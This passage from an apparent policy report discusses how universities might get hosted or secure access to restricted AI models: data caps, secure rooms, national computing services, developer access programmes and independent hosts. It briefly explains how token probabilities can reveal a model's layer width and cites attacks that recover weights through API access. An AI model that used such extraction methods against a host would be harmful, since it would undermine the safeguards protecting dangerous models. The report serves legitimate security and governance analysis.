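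Researchers can work within a tight download limit if they do most of their calculations on the host. Suppose a model produces 8,192 two-byte activations per token at one layer. A study of 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each would produce 1.6 gigabytes of activations at that layer, which would take nearly six months to download under RAND's example cap of 400 kilobytes an hour. If the researcher instead trains a probe on the host and downloads only one four-byte score per prompt, the results would total four kilobytes and take under a minute to download.

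Some details leak through much smaller outputs. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal the width of a model's internal layers. A language model computes its scores for perhaps 100,000 possible tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so the scores can vary only in as many independent ways as that list has entries. Someone who collects enough scores can work out the length of the list, which is the layer width. Charnock and colleagues also cite research in which attackers used deeper access to recover parts of a model, or even its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of different kinds of access on theft risk as an unanswered question, so a host should be cautious about promising that an interface is safe.

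A data cap does almost nothing to keep hazardous knowledge from getting out. A coronavirus genome has about 30,000 letters and fits in under eight kilobytes, so the same cap would let out more than 50 such genomes every hour. The host needs a person or program to check what the results contain, as UK Biobank learned with medical records. A researcher who finds a reliable way to remove a safeguard can also memorize the method and leave with it.

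Hurel and colleagues name seven security risks of outside access. Hosting reduces the risk of model theft but does less to prevent stolen logins, access that continues after a project ends, accidental exposure, or someone using the outputs to rebuild the model's abilities. A university still needs reasonable security when it holds no weights. SL2 would probably be enough for most projects, since the keeper of the weights can close a misused account.

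### Secure rooms and locked-down laptops

A researcher who needs more freedom than an API allows could work in a secure room. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed this after the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. They feared that developers would respond by restricting outside auditors to APIs, which would make interpretability work almost impossible. Their proposal is based on the SCIF, a room where governments let people read secret documents. Auditors would leave their phones outside, as in RAND's isolated room, and could then do whatever they liked with the model.

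Volkov and colleagues suggest putting secure rooms in universities and in cities with many AI companies, or using secure rooms that universities already have. If a university's room contains the machine that runs the model, the university holds a copy of the weights. If the room contains only screens and keyboards connected to computers run by whoever keeps the weights, the university holds no copy, and one room could serve projects with several developers.

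They also suggest a cheaper option, a laptop with no USB ports or printer connection that can only log in to the keeper's system. The keeper could watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely. Using the laptop would be much more convenient than travelling to a secure room, but nobody would search the user for a phone that could photograph the screen, so it suits work that displays summary results rather than dangerous sequences.

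Volkov and colleagues put off estimating what the rooms would cost and how much they would slow people down. They ask whether the slowdown would be 20 per cent or a factor of two or ten. This matters much more to a doctoral student, who might spend hundreds of days with a model, than to an auditor who visits for two weeks. As of late 2026, no developer appears to run such a room for university researchers as a regular service.

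### National computing services

Governments already run large computers for researchers, and one of these could host restricted models. The leading American candidate is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing, data and models from public and private partners. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 600 research teams, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF is now making it permanent, with an operations centre led by supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas.

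One part of NAIRR explores secure environments, but NSF describes it as serving research on controlled-access data, not restricted models. Separately, the San Diego centre has added a secure environment to one of its shared clusters. It meets NIST SP 800-171 and, according to Bruch (2026) in *SDSC System Launches Secure Environment for NIH Controlled Access Data Research*, is for NIH data, including dbGaP. The centre's experience with national AI services and controlled data would make it a sensible place to try hosting a restricted model, though NIST SP 800-171 falls well short of SL3.

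In May 2026 the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory launched a platform that gives the department's researchers remote access to AI models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). ALCF, the Argonne computing centre behind the service, keeps the part users interact with separate from the machines that run the models. That separation is a reasonable foundation for protecting weights, although ALCF says it is meant to provide flexibility, performance and compliance with policy.

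The department is also opening the American Science Cloud to 342 organisations, including universities, GovCIO reports. The cloud connects models, data and computers across the department's laboratories and is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. According to LawAI, the executive order behind the programme requires "uniform and stringent" data-access processes and strong vetting of outside users.

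These services could give many universities access to a restricted model without sending any of them a copy. None appears to have announced that it will let academics examine such a model's internals.

### What AI companies offer universities

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for institutions that might otherwise ask for the weights of a model with dangerous biological capabilities. As the company described it in mid-2026, the programme gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services, with more detailed answers on dual-use biology. Institutions must have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls and their planned work before granting access. OpenAI still blocks outputs associated with weapons or other acute risks, and monitors closely for abuse.

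OpenAI examines an institution's security and then gives it only hosted access. This combination is sensible because the detailed answers end up on the university's computers, and anyone who steals a login can use the less restricted model. But the programme suits researchers who want help with biology better than those who study safeguards, because a lab studying how the model's last defences fail needs to get past the blocks that OpenAI keeps in place.

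Anthropic's less restricted version for vetted partners is similar in this respect. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) also lists general access programmes that both companies have run for outside researchers. Bucknall and Trager describe OpenAI's as a subsidy for using its models. One doctoral student told them that running enough queries for statistically sound results was expensive. The subsidy helps with that cost but doesn't give researchers deeper access.

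Companies have given deeper access to a few outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the American and British government AI institutes, and pilots with two non-profit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research. Developers still decide whether to grant this access. A university researcher may find it easier to join a test by one of these organizations than to negotiate the same access alone.

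*Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what company staff and outsiders can do with a model may grow, and calls closing it a top priority for outside safety researchers. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, outsiders won't be able to query them at all.

### Depending on the keeper

Researchers who use a hosted model have to trust whoever runs it. The host can see their prompts, code and training data months before publication, and if the host is also the developer, it may be a competitor or the subject of the research. Bau notes that companies are reluctant to give their fine-tuning data to model developers for the same reason. A host could allow only a small security team to open the logs, and only after an alarm, but it couldn't promise complete privacy without giving up the monitoring that makes hosting safer.

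A developer can also refuse access to its critics. Even without that motive, a host that admits only people in priority fields may miss contributions that nobody foresaw, as *Beyond Release* points out. A copy of the weights doesn't help researchers whom the developer turns away at the start. It helps those whose results later embarrass the developer, because the developer can't cut them off simply by closing an account. This protection is limited if the licence lets the developer end the project and demand deletion, as Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome do.

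Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends fast-track appeals for researchers who lose access and safe harbour policies to protect people who test a model in good faith. It also asks policymakers to create an access programme with an independent mediator. The mediator is probably the most important of these, because an appeal to the developer itself is of little use in a real dispute.

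Hosted models can change or disappear during a project. Researchers benefit from studying older models, but developers often make them unavailable, according to *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023). In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after the Commerce Department's letter, and anyone in the middle of an experiment on them would have had to stop. If a similar letter had covered a copy on campus, the lab's US citizens and permanent residents could have continued working with it.

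Bucknall and Trager ask developers to keep each version available to researchers after newer ones appear. Storing an old model costs little. Keeping it loaded on GPUs is expensive, but a host can wait to load it until somebody needs it, as NDIF does with some models. Bau counts automatic model updates among the safety benefits of a shared service, but an update can disrupt a series of measurements already under way. The host could instead update its filters and login controls without changing the research version of the weights.

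The same problem makes results hard to reproduce, though a copy of the weights fixes less of it than people tend to assume. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer hadn't trained it that way. The weights alone might not have revealed the mistake, because they include no record of how the developer made them.

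Scientists elsewhere also can't use a restricted copy in one university's enclave to check the work. On a service like NDIF, the original group can publish its intervention graph, and another group with access can run the same experiment on the same model. If the host keeps that version of the model unchanged, hosted research should be easier to reproduce than research on private copies.

### An independent host

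Many of these objections are to the developer acting as host, and another organisation could host the models instead. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) suggested a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could do what with them. Bau imagines several hosts, some with technical protection for secret weights and others that both sides trust because they don't compete with either. The NSF-funded service would be the first neutral host in that plan.

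An independent host needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has to accept one more place from which they could leak. One extra copy is less risky than ten, and a sealed machine with confidential computing could keep even the host's administrators from reading the weights. But the host would need SL3 security for the most dangerous biological models, staff to review outputs, and a budget that doesn't depend on the developers whose models it holds. NDIF's $9 million paid for a service whose models anyone can download, so it is probably a poor guide to the full cost of such a host.

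Nobody appears to run an independent host for restricted models in late 2026. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, written after a May event, described current access arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. Small biological models would be the cheapest to host first, since many would fit on a single GPU. They would also need the strictest checks on outgoing data, because a cap on its volume protects small files poorly.
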